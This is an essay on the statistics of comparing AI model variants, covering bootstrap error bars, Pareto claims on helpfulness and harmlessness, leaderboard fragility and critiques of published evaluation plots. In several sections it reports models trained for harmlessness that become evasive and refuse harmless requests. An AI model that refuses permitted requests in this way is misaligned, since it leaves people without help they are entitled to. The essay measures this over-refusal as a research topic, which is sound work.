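Suppose seven equally good models answer the same 500 prompts and a judge compares every pair. Each model takes part in 3,000 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, each model's round-robin win rate would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. But each answer appears in six comparisons, and an unusually good answer will probably win most of them. If the judge ranks the seven answers to each prompt consistently, and every order is equally likely, the standard error is 1.5 points.

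The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps all 21 verdicts for each prompt drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the win rates or refits the ratings, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap. In that study, four models proposed experiments based on 200 small sets of research papers, and the bootstrap resamples those sets instead of prompts.

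Prompts may not be independent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French chatbot arena, resamples individual votes and notes that this method cannot account for people who voted more than once.

Separate error bars for each model can understate the uncertainty in the difference between two models. In the example with seven equal models, treating two models' errors of 1.5 points as independent gives an error of 2.1 points for the difference. The correct figure is 2.3, because when the two models are compared with each other, a win for one is a loss for the other.

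For close variants, the mistake is larger and in the opposite direction, because combining the models' separate errors overstates the error of the difference. Suppose two of the seven models tie on 80% of the prompts and have the same results against every opponent on those prompts. Their separate errors now combine to 1.9 points, but the error of the difference is 1.0 points, because luck on the tied prompts affects both models equally. Their error bars can overlap even when the difference between them is significant.

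The evaluator can get the right figure by calculating the difference between the two models in every resample. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also gives a formula that needs no resampling:

standard error = √( [sum over prompts of (d(i) − D)²] / (n(n − 1)) ),

where d(i) is the difference between the models' scores on prompt i, D is the average difference and n is the number of prompts.

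Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why one error bar per model cannot suit every comparison. Two variants may resemble each other much more than either resembles the baseline, and Elo mixes their direct results with their results against all the other models. In one of Wang's examples, models from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint attempted the same 500 coding tasks. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the runs. Comparing them task by task put them 1.7 standard errors apart, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

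Adding prompts does not reduce every error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from the choice of judge, the wording of its instructions and the randomness setting stays the same however many items the judge evaluates. Training also adds variation, because the same method can produce a better or worse variant with a different random seed, so comparing one variant from each method gives better evidence about those two variants than about the methods.

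### Two axes need two tests

A claim that a variant is better on both axes needs a test on each, and both must pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing when there is no real improvement, no stricter threshold is necessary. When the claim is false, the variant fails to improve on at least one axis, and the test on that axis passes at most 5% of the time, so both tests pass together at most 5% of the time. A stricter threshold is often needed when either result alone would support the claim, because two independent tests would then give a false positive 9.75% of the time if neither axis had improved.

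Requiring both tests to detect an improvement makes the evaluator miss more real ones. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and the errors are independent, both tests detect it only 64% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about an 89% chance of detecting the gain, which takes about 31% more prompts on each axis.

A Pareto improvement doesn't require a gain on both axes, so a developer may claim that a variant is more helpful and no less harmless. Finding no significant loss of harmlessness is not enough to support this claim. If the variant wins 49% of 500 harmlessness comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 53%, so the variant could still be less harmless. A smaller test is even more likely to miss a loss. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 40% would not be significantly below half.

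To show that a variant is no worse, the developer has to state how large a loss is acceptable. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the variant passes if the lower end of the interval for its win rate is above 47%. A variant exactly as harmless as the old model would need about 2,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. With 500 prompts, the margin would have to be about 6 points to give the same chance of passing.

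The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results, or almost any result could pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that sets such margins in advance. The paper also compares two samples from the same model to show how large a difference the procedure finds when there is no real difference.

### Choosing the best of many variants

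Suppose n models are equally good, so that each axis ranks them in a random order, and the two orders are independent. List the models by helpfulness, best first. The model in place k is undominated only if its harmlessness score is higher than those of all k − 1 models above it. Among k equally good models, the chance that a given one has the highest harmlessness score is 1/k. Since a model is equally likely to be in any place on the list, its chance of being undominated is

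H(n) / n, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives an integral for any number of axes that reduces to this result when there are two axes.

Suppose a baseline is compared with 20 variants that are equally good. The baseline's chance of being undominated among the 21 models is H(21)/21, where H(21) is the 21st harmonic number, about 3.65. That gives a 17.4% chance. The rest of the time, at least one variant appears to be a Pareto improvement on the baseline.

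| Equal variants compared with the baseline | Chance that at least one appears better on both axes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 91% |

More prompts would shrink the apparent gains but not change these percentages. If the errors on the two axes tend to go in the same direction, for example because the judge favours longer answers on both, the chance for 20 variants can rise as high as 95%. If they tend to go in opposite directions, the chance falls.

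Significance tests help, but a developer who tests many variants needs a stricter threshold. Suppose 20 variants are all more helpful than the baseline and exactly as harmless. Most will pass the helpfulness test, so only the harmlessness test protects against a false claim of improvement on both axes. If the 20 harmlessness tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, at least one variant will falsely pass 64% of the time. Using a 0.25% level for each test keeps the overall chance of a false pass to 5% or less.

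Selection also exaggerates the size of a gain. If 20 equally good variants have independent errors of 15.5 Elo points, the highest rating among them will be about 29 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's own experiment on the Arena, two versions of the model Aya-Vision-32B received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. A developer who published only the higher rating would be reporting some luck along with any real difference between the versions.

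Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each extra entry to a lottery ticket. If n developers have equally good models and one enters k copies, that developer's chance of first place rises from 1/n to k / (k + n − 1). With ten developers and five copies, it rises from 10% to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's published ratings, some models rose seven or more places when their developer entered one extra copy. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so these gains came from chance, not from the distortions that near-copies cause when votes don't fit Bradley-Terry.

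Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. A model could then never score higher than one its developer had ranked above it, so developers would no longer benefit from waiting to see which copy scores well by chance.

### Re-testing on new prompts

A developer can also choose a variant on one set of prompts and measure it on another. The second set played no part in the choice, so luck on the first set doesn't inflate the new result. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, note that models on the frontier in the first set may not be on it in the second.

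In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used this approach to improve a safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests (attack success) and how often it refused harmless ones (over-refusal). They divided 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into three sets of 100, using the first to optimise the instruction, the second to select checkpoints and the third for the final test.

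They tried four ways of changing the instruction. Two used "soft" tokens, which are numbers that the model processes like words but do not correspond to readable text.

| Change to the instruction | Checkpoints better on both rates at selection | Still better on both in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace all of it with soft tokens | 11 | 10 |
| Add unrestricted text | 11 | 10 |
| Add fairly readable text | 65 | 31 |
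| Add soft tokens | 0 | – |

The last method produced no checkpoint that lowered both rates, so Dherin and colleagues re-tested the ten that came closest. In the final test, all ten significantly reduced attack success, by up to 4.68 percentage points. All ten also increased over-refusal, by 1.05 to 1.89 points, though none of these increases was significant. But the increase appeared in both sets of prompts, and the researchers treat it as a mild bias towards refusal, not as noise.

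The readable text shows why re-testing is useful, since more than half of the apparent improvements disappeared. If the errors were independent, a checkpoint no different from the original would look better on both rates a quarter of the time, so 31 out of 65 is only moderate support. The first two methods each succeeded 10 times out of 11, which is more convincing, although checkpoints of the same method are probably too similar to count as separate confirmations.

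The strongest checkpoint of the first method lowered attack success by 3.86 points and over-refusal by 4.04 points, and both reductions were statistically significant. However, the confidence intervals come from five repeated runs on the same 100 pairs of requests. They reflect randomness in the model's responses but not in the choice of requests, so a different 100 pairs could move the result outside those intervals.

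### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In the study by Huang and colleagues, removing 0.003% of the votes, or two out of 57,477, changed the top model. Both models that swapped places were preview versions of GPT-4, and neither vote compared them directly. In each vote, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such losses have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit because it gives the stronger model a high chance of winning.

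When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Arena also publishes ranks that treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Under that rule, changing which models ranked first required removing 29 votes.

The top ranking was harder to change in MT-bench, a smaller but more carefully designed dataset. Its 80 questions were written to separate models by ability, and experts judged the answers. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human verdicts, or 2.7%. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may have made the leader easier to identify.

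In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tested reversing votes and found that three reversals were enough to change the top model on the same Chatbot Arena data. Their search needed five removals to change it, while Huang and colleagues needed two, so these methods do not always find the smallest number. Across seven datasets, moving one model far enough above another that their confidence intervals did not overlap took about 13 times as many changes as just reversing their order.

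Removing a whole model can have wider effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data, along with its votes, 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. Some of that movement could come from losing 6% of the votes rather than from losing an opponent. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

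Fleisig and colleagues also found that models just below a cluster of similar scores were among the easiest to move up the ranking, because a small gain in rating takes them past several others. Close variants form this kind of cluster, so a rise of several places among them may reflect only a few votes.

Direct comparisons can be fragile too. If one variant beats another by 275 to 225 on 500 prompts, the result is significant at the 5% level, but reversing four of the leading variant's wins would make it insignificant. Reversing 26 would put the other variant ahead. If the score were 260 to 240, which is not significant, reversing 11 would put the other variant ahead.

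## What do published helpfulness and harmlessness plots show?

Published plots often support a narrower claim than a Pareto improvement, mainly because the harmlessness axis tends to measure more than harm. It is unknown whether the choice of models in the pool has ever reversed a published result. Between 2022 and 2024, Anthropic researchers published ratings of their own variants against one another, but apparently not the head-to-head win rates that could reveal a reversal. The newer studies below mostly score each model separately or compare it with a fixed opponent, so adding another variant would not move the points.

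### Sparrow's two fixed opponents

An early plot avoided pool effects by comparing each variant with the same two baselines. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web for evidence. To measure helpfulness, they showed people three answers, one from the variant being tested and one from each baseline. Both baselines were the language model Chinchilla with a hand-written prompt, but one always searched the web and the other never did. With only one baseline, people might have favoured answers with evidence, or answers without it, by default. If all three models were equally good, the variant would win a third of the time.

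The other axis was the rate of rule-breaking. Each participant received one rule, such as a ban on making threats or offering financial advice, tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. (The paper mentions showing models to raters "in a round-robin fashion", but this means that the models took turns, not that they competed with each other.)

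Neither score depends on which other variants the researchers tested, so adding or removing variants could not reverse any result on this plot. The preference rate does depend on the two baselines, and it cannot show which of two Sparrow variants people would prefer in a direct comparison.

The evidence that training improved on the prompted model is stronger. In another experiment, Glaese and colleagues compared several variants directly with prompted Chinchilla. Training on preferences alone made people favor the answers much more often but increased rule violations. Adding adversarial conversations and a reward for following the rules produced the lowest violation rate, and people still substantially preferred the answers to prompted Chinchilla's. This supports a Pareto improvement over the baseline, because preference was measured in direct comparisons with it and rule violations were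 measured separately.

But the improvement is in an average over 18 rules, and training did not fix violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The plot's error bars show 68% intervals, about half as wide as the more common 95% intervals.

### Constitutional AI's pool of 24 snapshots

In Constitutional AI training, an AI model guided by written principles judges harmlessness in place of people. Bai and colleagues plotted Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness for many snapshots of their training runs. Some runs used human feedback on helpfulness only, some used human feedback on both, and some used the constitutional method. The plot supports their claim that constitutional models are less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

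The ratings for 24 snapshots, including models of different sizes, came from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 evidently for harmlessness. If the comparisons were spread evenly across the 276 possible pairs, each pair would have had about 37 for helpfulness and 29 for harmlessness. A head-to-head win rate from 29 comparisons has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to separate close variants.

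Fitting ratings makes sense here because each snapshot would have taken part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons overall, but only about 29 against any particular rival. The order of two close snapshots would therefore depend mostly on how they did against the other 22 snapshots, many of which were checkpoints of the same few runs. This would not matter if strong stochastic transitivity held, but one cannot tell from the ratings alone whether it did.

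### How an instruction to raters changed the harmlessness axis

There is better evidence of a different problem, a change in the instructions given to workers. In Bai and colleagues' earlier study of human feedback, workers testing for harm chose the more harmful response. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, such as "I can't answer that", when both were similarly harmless.

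After this change, the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only model and the helpful-and-harmless model was much smaller than in the earlier plot. Bai and colleagues believe the instruction caused this, because penalising evasiveness lowers the helpful-and-harmless model's score and raises the helpful-only model's score. Their explanation is plausible, but they also hired workers through a different company, used improved base models and started the training differently, and the pool was different.

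An invented example shows how much an instruction to penalise evasiveness could change the results. Suppose the helpful-and-harmless model is less harmful than the other model on 40 of 100 prompts and equally harmless on the other 60. If workers split those 60 evenly, the helpful-and-harmless model wins 70% of the comparisons, a lead of 147 Elo points. If workers penalise evasiveness and the helpful-and-harmless model wins only 20 of the 60, its win rate falls to 60% and its lead to 70 points. If it wins only 10, the lead disappears, even though the amount of harm is the same in all three cases.

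A similar shift may have occurred during training. The helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness Elo fell in the later stages, which Bai and colleagues attribute to increasingly evasive answers. They also measured harm without comparing models. In earlier experiments, workers tried to provoke a single model into harmful behaviour and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 test prompts. On this "absolute harmfulness score", the helpful-and-harmless model became steadily less harmful.

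So one measure of harmlessness got worse while the other improved. The new instruction is enough to explain this divergence, so it doesn't prove a pool effect. It suggests that the Elo axis measured a mixture of low harm and willingness to engage. The absolute score is an imperfect check, since Bai and colleagues warn that differences in how workers use the scale may leave it poorly calibrated.

Part of the claim for Constitutional AI also holds on the absolute score, where the constitutional models became less harmful during training and the helpful-only model became more harmful. The constitutional models' advantage over the helpful-and-harmless model is harder to interpret, because Bai and colleagues designed the new method to avoid evasive answers and the instruction favored non-evasive ones. Explaining a refusal may well be better than giving a stock reply, but that is a different improvement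 from causing less harm.

Ratings can also shift even when nobody deliberately changes the instructions. In the human feedback study, Bai and colleagues found that some models' Elo scores were closer together than those of similar models in an even earlier paper. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models sampled text. But they also suspected that workers' expectations might have changed, because the workers had mostly been talking to better models before the test.

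### Evasive answers can lose on both axes

The same instruction had a clearer effect in a later experiment. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn to be harmless from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The researchers trained three models from the same partly trained, helpful-only model. They trained one with the usual constitutional method and the other two with the humanity principle, one with human feedback on helpfulness and one without.

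| Model | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo | Absolute harmfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual constitutional method | High | High | Most harmful of the three |
| Humanity principle with helpfulness feedback | About the same | Slightly lower | Less harmful |
| Humanity principle alone | Fell throughout training | Fell late in training | Least harmful |

The model trained on the humanity principle alone became evasive. Workers marked it down for this on both tests, so it fell on the harmlessness axis even as its absolute score improved.

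The comparison between the other two models matters more for a Pareto claim, because the result depends on how harmlessness is measured. The two were about equally helpful, so whichever was less harmful would appear to dominate. The usual constitutional model was slightly ahead on the harmlessness ratings, but the model trained on the humanity principle was less harmful on the absolute score. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harmfulness and need not be correlated.

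When evasive answers lose on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two axes partly measure the same thing. A variant that learns to engage with difficult questions can then score higher on both because of that one change. This may be an improvement, but it is weaker evidence of progress on two separate goals than it appears on the plot.

Plots can use the same axis label for scores calculated in different ways. Kundu and colleagues also report Elo scores for traits such as a stated desire for power, but these came from a preference model that scored each response separately. They set zero at the score of a fixed reply, "I can't help you with that." Unlike the ratings from workers' comparisons, these scores would stay the same if another model were added to the study.

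### How separate are helpfulness and harmlessness?

How much helpfulness and harmlessness overlap depends on the prompts and on how researchers define each quality. Bai and colleagues found a strong conflict between the two in their data. Preference models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, but those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise. A plot that measures helpfulness with standard questions could therefore show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that a plot using adversarial questions would not.

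Lee and colleagues propose a simple check that doesn't depend on any alignment method. They take a model trained for neither quality, score its responses with a reward model for each quality, and count how often the two scores put a pair of responses in the same order. Agreement near 50% means the scores are roughly unrelated, and lower agreement means they conflict. On dialogue, the scores systematically conflicted, so improving one quality usually reduced the other. On summarisation, agreement was close to 50%.

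The choice of scorer can also affect the frontier. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality, the frontier of one method, MAESTRO, shrank to a single point because its responses were nearly identical whatever weights they requested. A method that can make trade-offs may therefore still have a short frontier if the two scores barely conflict.

### Three models and small differences

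*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared only three models, far fewer than the 2022 plot. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained one model on the resulting "Public" constitution and another on Anthropic's "Standard" constitution. The training was otherwise identical, down to the random seeds. The third model was Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2, whose ratings they set to zero. People made 500 comparisons of each pair.

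| Model | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public constitution | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 0.0 ± 8.9 |
| Standard constitution | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These gaps are small. A 22-point lead predicts a win rate of 53.2%, and a 2-point lead predicts 50.3%. The paper's table labels the last column "harmfulness", but the text calls it harmlessness and treats a higher score as better.

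Huang and colleagues describe the 22-point difference as only just statistically significant, which may overstate the evidence. If the 500 comparisons for each pair were independent and had no ties, the difference between two fitted ratings would have a standard error of about 12.7 points. A gap of 22 would be 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Several comparisons could also come from the same conversation, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

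The paper's summary calls the Public and Standard models equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness. The data are consistent with equivalence but do not establish it, since a 95% interval for the Public model's harmlessness deficit would extend to about 47 Elo points, or a 43% win rate against the Standard model. The stronger evidence for the Public model comes from a separate benchmark, where it shows less bias on all nine social dimensions and its scores do not depend on the other models.

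### A clear trade-off without a pool

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) plots separate safety and helpfulness scores for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A language model read the record of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 3 for safety and again for helpfulness. Most requests were legitimate but left out important information, such as one that asked for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without giving the amount.

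Plaut trained four open-weight models on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other in both orders, and on both together. Each was done at two training strengths, for 40 combinations in total. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained on average. But across all the combinations, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness. A straight line explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), and there were no clear Pareto improvements on the original models. Training on both together also gave results near the same line.

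Several features make this result convincing. Separate scores can show every variant improving at once, which average win rates in a pool cannot. Plaut also used tasks that were not in the training set, tested each model with the judge that had not supplied its training data, and averaged the results over three random seeds and two AI judges.

ToolEmu's original helpfulness instruction essentially asked whether the agent had completed the task safely, so an agent could raise both its helpfulness and safety scores just by becoming safer. Plaut removed the references to safety to keep this overlap from distorting the result. Across the attempts used to build the training data, the two scores then had almost no correlation, with an R-squared of 0.01. The trade-off among trained models therefore does not simply follow from how the judges assigned scores.

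An agent could avoid the trade-off between safety and helpfulness by gathering information before acting, which could earn it a 3 on both. GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness with one of the judges. The trained models didn't learn to gather information first, even though their training data included examples. Plaut tested only one training method, DPO, on one benchmark, and had less data for training on both qualities together. A different method might find a Pareto improvement.

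### When a frontier and a win rate disagree

RACO, a newer training method for conflicting goals, shows why a frontier plot and a head-to-head comparison of two models can give different impressions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* trains variants with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two fixed models score the variants' answers to safety-related prompts from BeaverTails, and the frontier plot shows those scores.

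In the paper, GPT-5.1 also compared RACO with two rival methods at the same weights. Each verdict combined helpfulness and harmlessness, with priority given to harmlessness. RACO won less than half the time in six of the 24 comparisons, with a lowest win rate of 43.4%. All six involved Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemma3-4B-Instruct. Yet the paper singles out RACO's frontier for these two models because only RACO consistently balanced both qualities.

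The explanation offered is that, when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful. If so, the RACO variant was not a Pareto improvement on the rival trained with the same weights. RACO's frontier could still be better overall, because a RACO variant trained with different weights might beat that rival on both scores.

The six losses are weak evidence against the method. The published percentages all match whole numbers of wins out of 166. If each percentage comes from 166 independent verdicts, its standard error is about 4 percentage points, and none of the six win rates is significantly below 50%.

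### SHARD's direct comparison with the original model

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that aims to reduce unnecessary refusals. Each model rewrote a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, revised its own answer to serve that need safely, and was then trained on its improved answers. The study tested seven models. An AI judge, Gemma-4-31B, compared the new answers with the original model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

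This design suits a claim that training improved the original model, because it compares against the original on both axes. SHARD's trained version of Llama 3.1 8B won 89.7% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 9.1%. Results were significantly positive for every model except the two from Mistral.

The harmlessness results were almost all ties. When the models rewrote their answers without extra training, 90.6 to 100% of comparisons tied, depending on the model and dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B on a dataset of 939 prompts, 99.5% tied, so the judge picked a winner on only about five prompts. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern, and it matters more whether the judge would have detected an increase in harm.

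On a random sample of 50 comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on harmlessness 81.6% of the time. If nearly all the judge's verdicts in this sample were ties, then in most of the disagreements people probably saw a difference that the judge did not. The reported agreement rate doesn't show which model's answers they found more harmful.

Because ties might hide unsafe answers, Manoranjan and colleagues ran separate safety tests. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, rated 91.5 to 100% of SHARD's answers safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial attacks, models that were safe before the change remained safe. These results make a large loss of harmlessness unlikely, although the classifier still rated 8.5% of the weakest model's answers unsafe.

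The helpfulness gain also depends heavily on the prompts. Before extra training, the seven models' average results on the larger dataset varied with how harmful the request appeared.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Helpfulness wins minus losses, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 297 | −0.1 |
| Mildly sensitive | 328 | −2.5 |
| Moderately harmful | 1,206 | +24.0 |
| Highly harmful | 1,436 | +42.0 |

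About 81% of the prompts were moderately or highly harmful. On those, the original model often refused, while SHARD offered something useful. SHARD showed no gain on benign prompts, so someone who mostly asks ordinary questions might notice no improvement. The results support the claim that SHARD responds more helpfully to sensitive requests with little apparent loss of safety, but not that it is more helpful in general.

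The researchers also used Gemma to choose the training examples, so a model could have learned to produce answers that judge favors. Results from two other AI judges, not used in training, led to the same overall conclusion.

### Can readers check for a reversal?

Testing for a reversal caused by the pool requires head-to-head win rates for every pair of models on both axes, which none of these papers appears to publish. This omission matters little for Sparrow, Plaut's agents and the frontiers based on reward models, because their coordinates don't depend on a pool. It matters more for the three Anthropic studies and for newer work that averages wins over a pool, such as Beikzadeh and colleagues' comparison of psychotherapy models.

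The harmlessness ratings in Huang and colleagues' study determine each model's total wins but not how those wins divide between its two opponents. With only three models, one more number would be enough to determine that split. Both rows below would give the Standard model a 22-point lead and the other two models equal ratings.

| Possible results | Standard against Public | Standard against Claude Instant | Public against Claude Instant |
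| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ratings fit exactly | 53.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| The results form a cycle | 48.2% | 58.2% | 45.0% |

In the second row, the Public model beats the Standard model directly despite its lower rating. There is no sign that this happened, and cycles among averaged win rates seem to be rare, but publishing the direct result between the two models would have settled the question. With 24 snapshots, as in *Constitutional AI*, the ratings leave 253 direct win rates undetermined on each axis.

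The SHARD paper comes closest to allowing a check, at least for helpfulness. Manoranjan and colleagues compared all three pairs among the original model, SHARD and HHTune (a version trained on human preferences). Neither SHARD nor HHTune differed clearly from the original on the Mistral models. But SHARD significantly beat HHTune on six of the seven models, so it must have done so on at least one Mistral model.

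That pattern is compatible with a consistent order if SHARD is slightly better than the original and the original is slightly better than HHTune. If SHARD is slightly worse than the original, strong stochastic transitivity would require the original to beat HHTune by at least as much as SHARD does. Significance tests alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

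## Which measurements support a claim of improvement better?

The best evidence that a new variant improves on an old one is a direct comparison of the two, run separately for each quality. Other measurements suit other questions. The table below lists the cost of each measurement for one quality with 500 prompts.

| Question | Measurement | Judgments needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
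| Do judges prefer the new variant to the old one? | Direct comparison | 500 | The result may not carry over to earlier versions |
| Are successive models improving? | Comparison with five frozen opponents | 2,500 per model | Any bias in the choice of opponents stays |
| How often does a model cause harm or refuse? | Absolute score | 500 per model | Scores can be badly calibrated or reach the end of the scale |
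| Which of seven models is hardest to beat? | Copy-proof rating from a full round-robin | 10,500 | Many models tie, and small changes can have large effects |

Asking for verdicts in both orders doubles the cost of every pairwise measurement.

### Direct comparison and its limits over time

A direct comparison of two models doesn't depend on any third model, but a series of direct comparisons can mislead if small losses add up. Suppose a developer accepts any release that wins at least 47% of harmlessness comparisons with the previous release, and each release wins 48%. Every release passes, but if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the fifth new release wins only 40% of comparisons with the original.

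Intransitive preferences can make the series circular. In the earlier example with coding, advice and factual questions, A beats B, C beats A and B beats C, each on 67% of prompts. A developer could replace B with A, A with C, and then C with B, reporting a clear win each time, and end up with the original model.

A comparison with a much older version as well as the latest one guards against both problems. It costs another 500 judgments per axis.

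### Frozen opponents

If every new model faces the same opponents on the same prompts with the same judge, its score doesn't depend on what else the developer has trained. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in AAArena, a benchmark where AI agents write programs that play 12 games. The opponents are 1,920 archived programs from a student competition at Tsinghua University, 44 to 323 per game, and their Elo ratings stay fixed throughout each run.

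Freezing the opponents also preserves any bias in their selection. In the running example, a frozen set containing only C would favour B over A by 80% to 60% in every future evaluation. AAArena counts programs rather than people in its pools, so a contestant who entered several similar programs could have extra influence.

Developers can also learn to beat particular opponents. AAArena makes this part of the task. An agent can choose opponents for up to 128 practice matches and test up to 16 versions against the whole pool, and its score is the best rating any version achieves. That is a reasonable test of learning, but a developer who tuned a variant this way couldn't assume it would do equally well against new opponents.

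Frozen opponents eventually become too weak to distinguish between agents. All seven AI configurations in the study reached first place in the maze game Rollman, so rank doesn't separate them there. Their Elo ratings ranged from 534 to 1,010, but these partly reflect when each run ended, because runs stopped once the agent reached first place.

The alternative is to let the pool grow and anchor the scale. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena does this. On this platform, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, language models play each other at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. As the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, the researchers refitted all the Bradley-Terry ratings and shifted them so that a group of unchanged models kept the same mean rating as in the first release.

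Anchoring keeps the reference level steady, but the gaps between models can still change. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 Elo points in the first release and by 26 in the later one. New opponents may not be the only reason for the wider gap, because the platform also re-ran eight of the original models with updated software. The order of the other 15 models hardly changed. The published rank correlation of 0.96 corresponds to two swapped pairs out of 105, and no model moved more than one place.

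This kind of evaluation is expensive. The 39-model version took 147,015 matches and about $1.4 million in model fees. It would have cost $3.8 million without a scheduler that runs fewer matches for pairs whose order already looks settled. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their allotted matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

The scheduler uses a Bradley-Terry fit to judge which pairs are settled, so results against third models can make it stop early. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the resulting uneven schedule can affect the ranking. Plomecka and colleagues tested this on a complete chess tournament between 18 models. The scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put about 1.1% of pairs in a different order from the full tournament. This is reassuring for chess, the only game tested, but it is weak evidence about a pool of close variants.

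Game Arena also plots Elo against cost per turn. All six models on its Pareto frontier joined after the first release. Plomecka and colleagues state that the ratings still depend on the pool of models and that the frontier can change between releases.

### Scoring answers one at a time

An absolute score describes a model without comparing it to others. Examples are the share of harmful requests the model complies with, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and the average grade of its answers.

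Rates become less useful near 0% or 100%. If a model complies with none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, and the test cannot distinguish it from another model that also scores zero. Harder requests would help, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

Grades have a different problem, because the judge has to use the scale consistently. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared grading with pairwise judging for picking the best answer to a prompt. It measured recovery, which is how much the judge's choice improves on a random one, as a percentage of how much a perfect choice would.

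| Task and judge | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from pairwise verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of four answers, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four answers, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Better of two answers, GPT-5, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The rows cover different sets of answers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. With four answers, scoring each one separately beat a full round-robin for GPT-5, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini. With two answers, pairwise judging did much better than separate scoring.

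Ties explain much of the result for two answers. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for its direct comparisons. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison nearly always chose one answer, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

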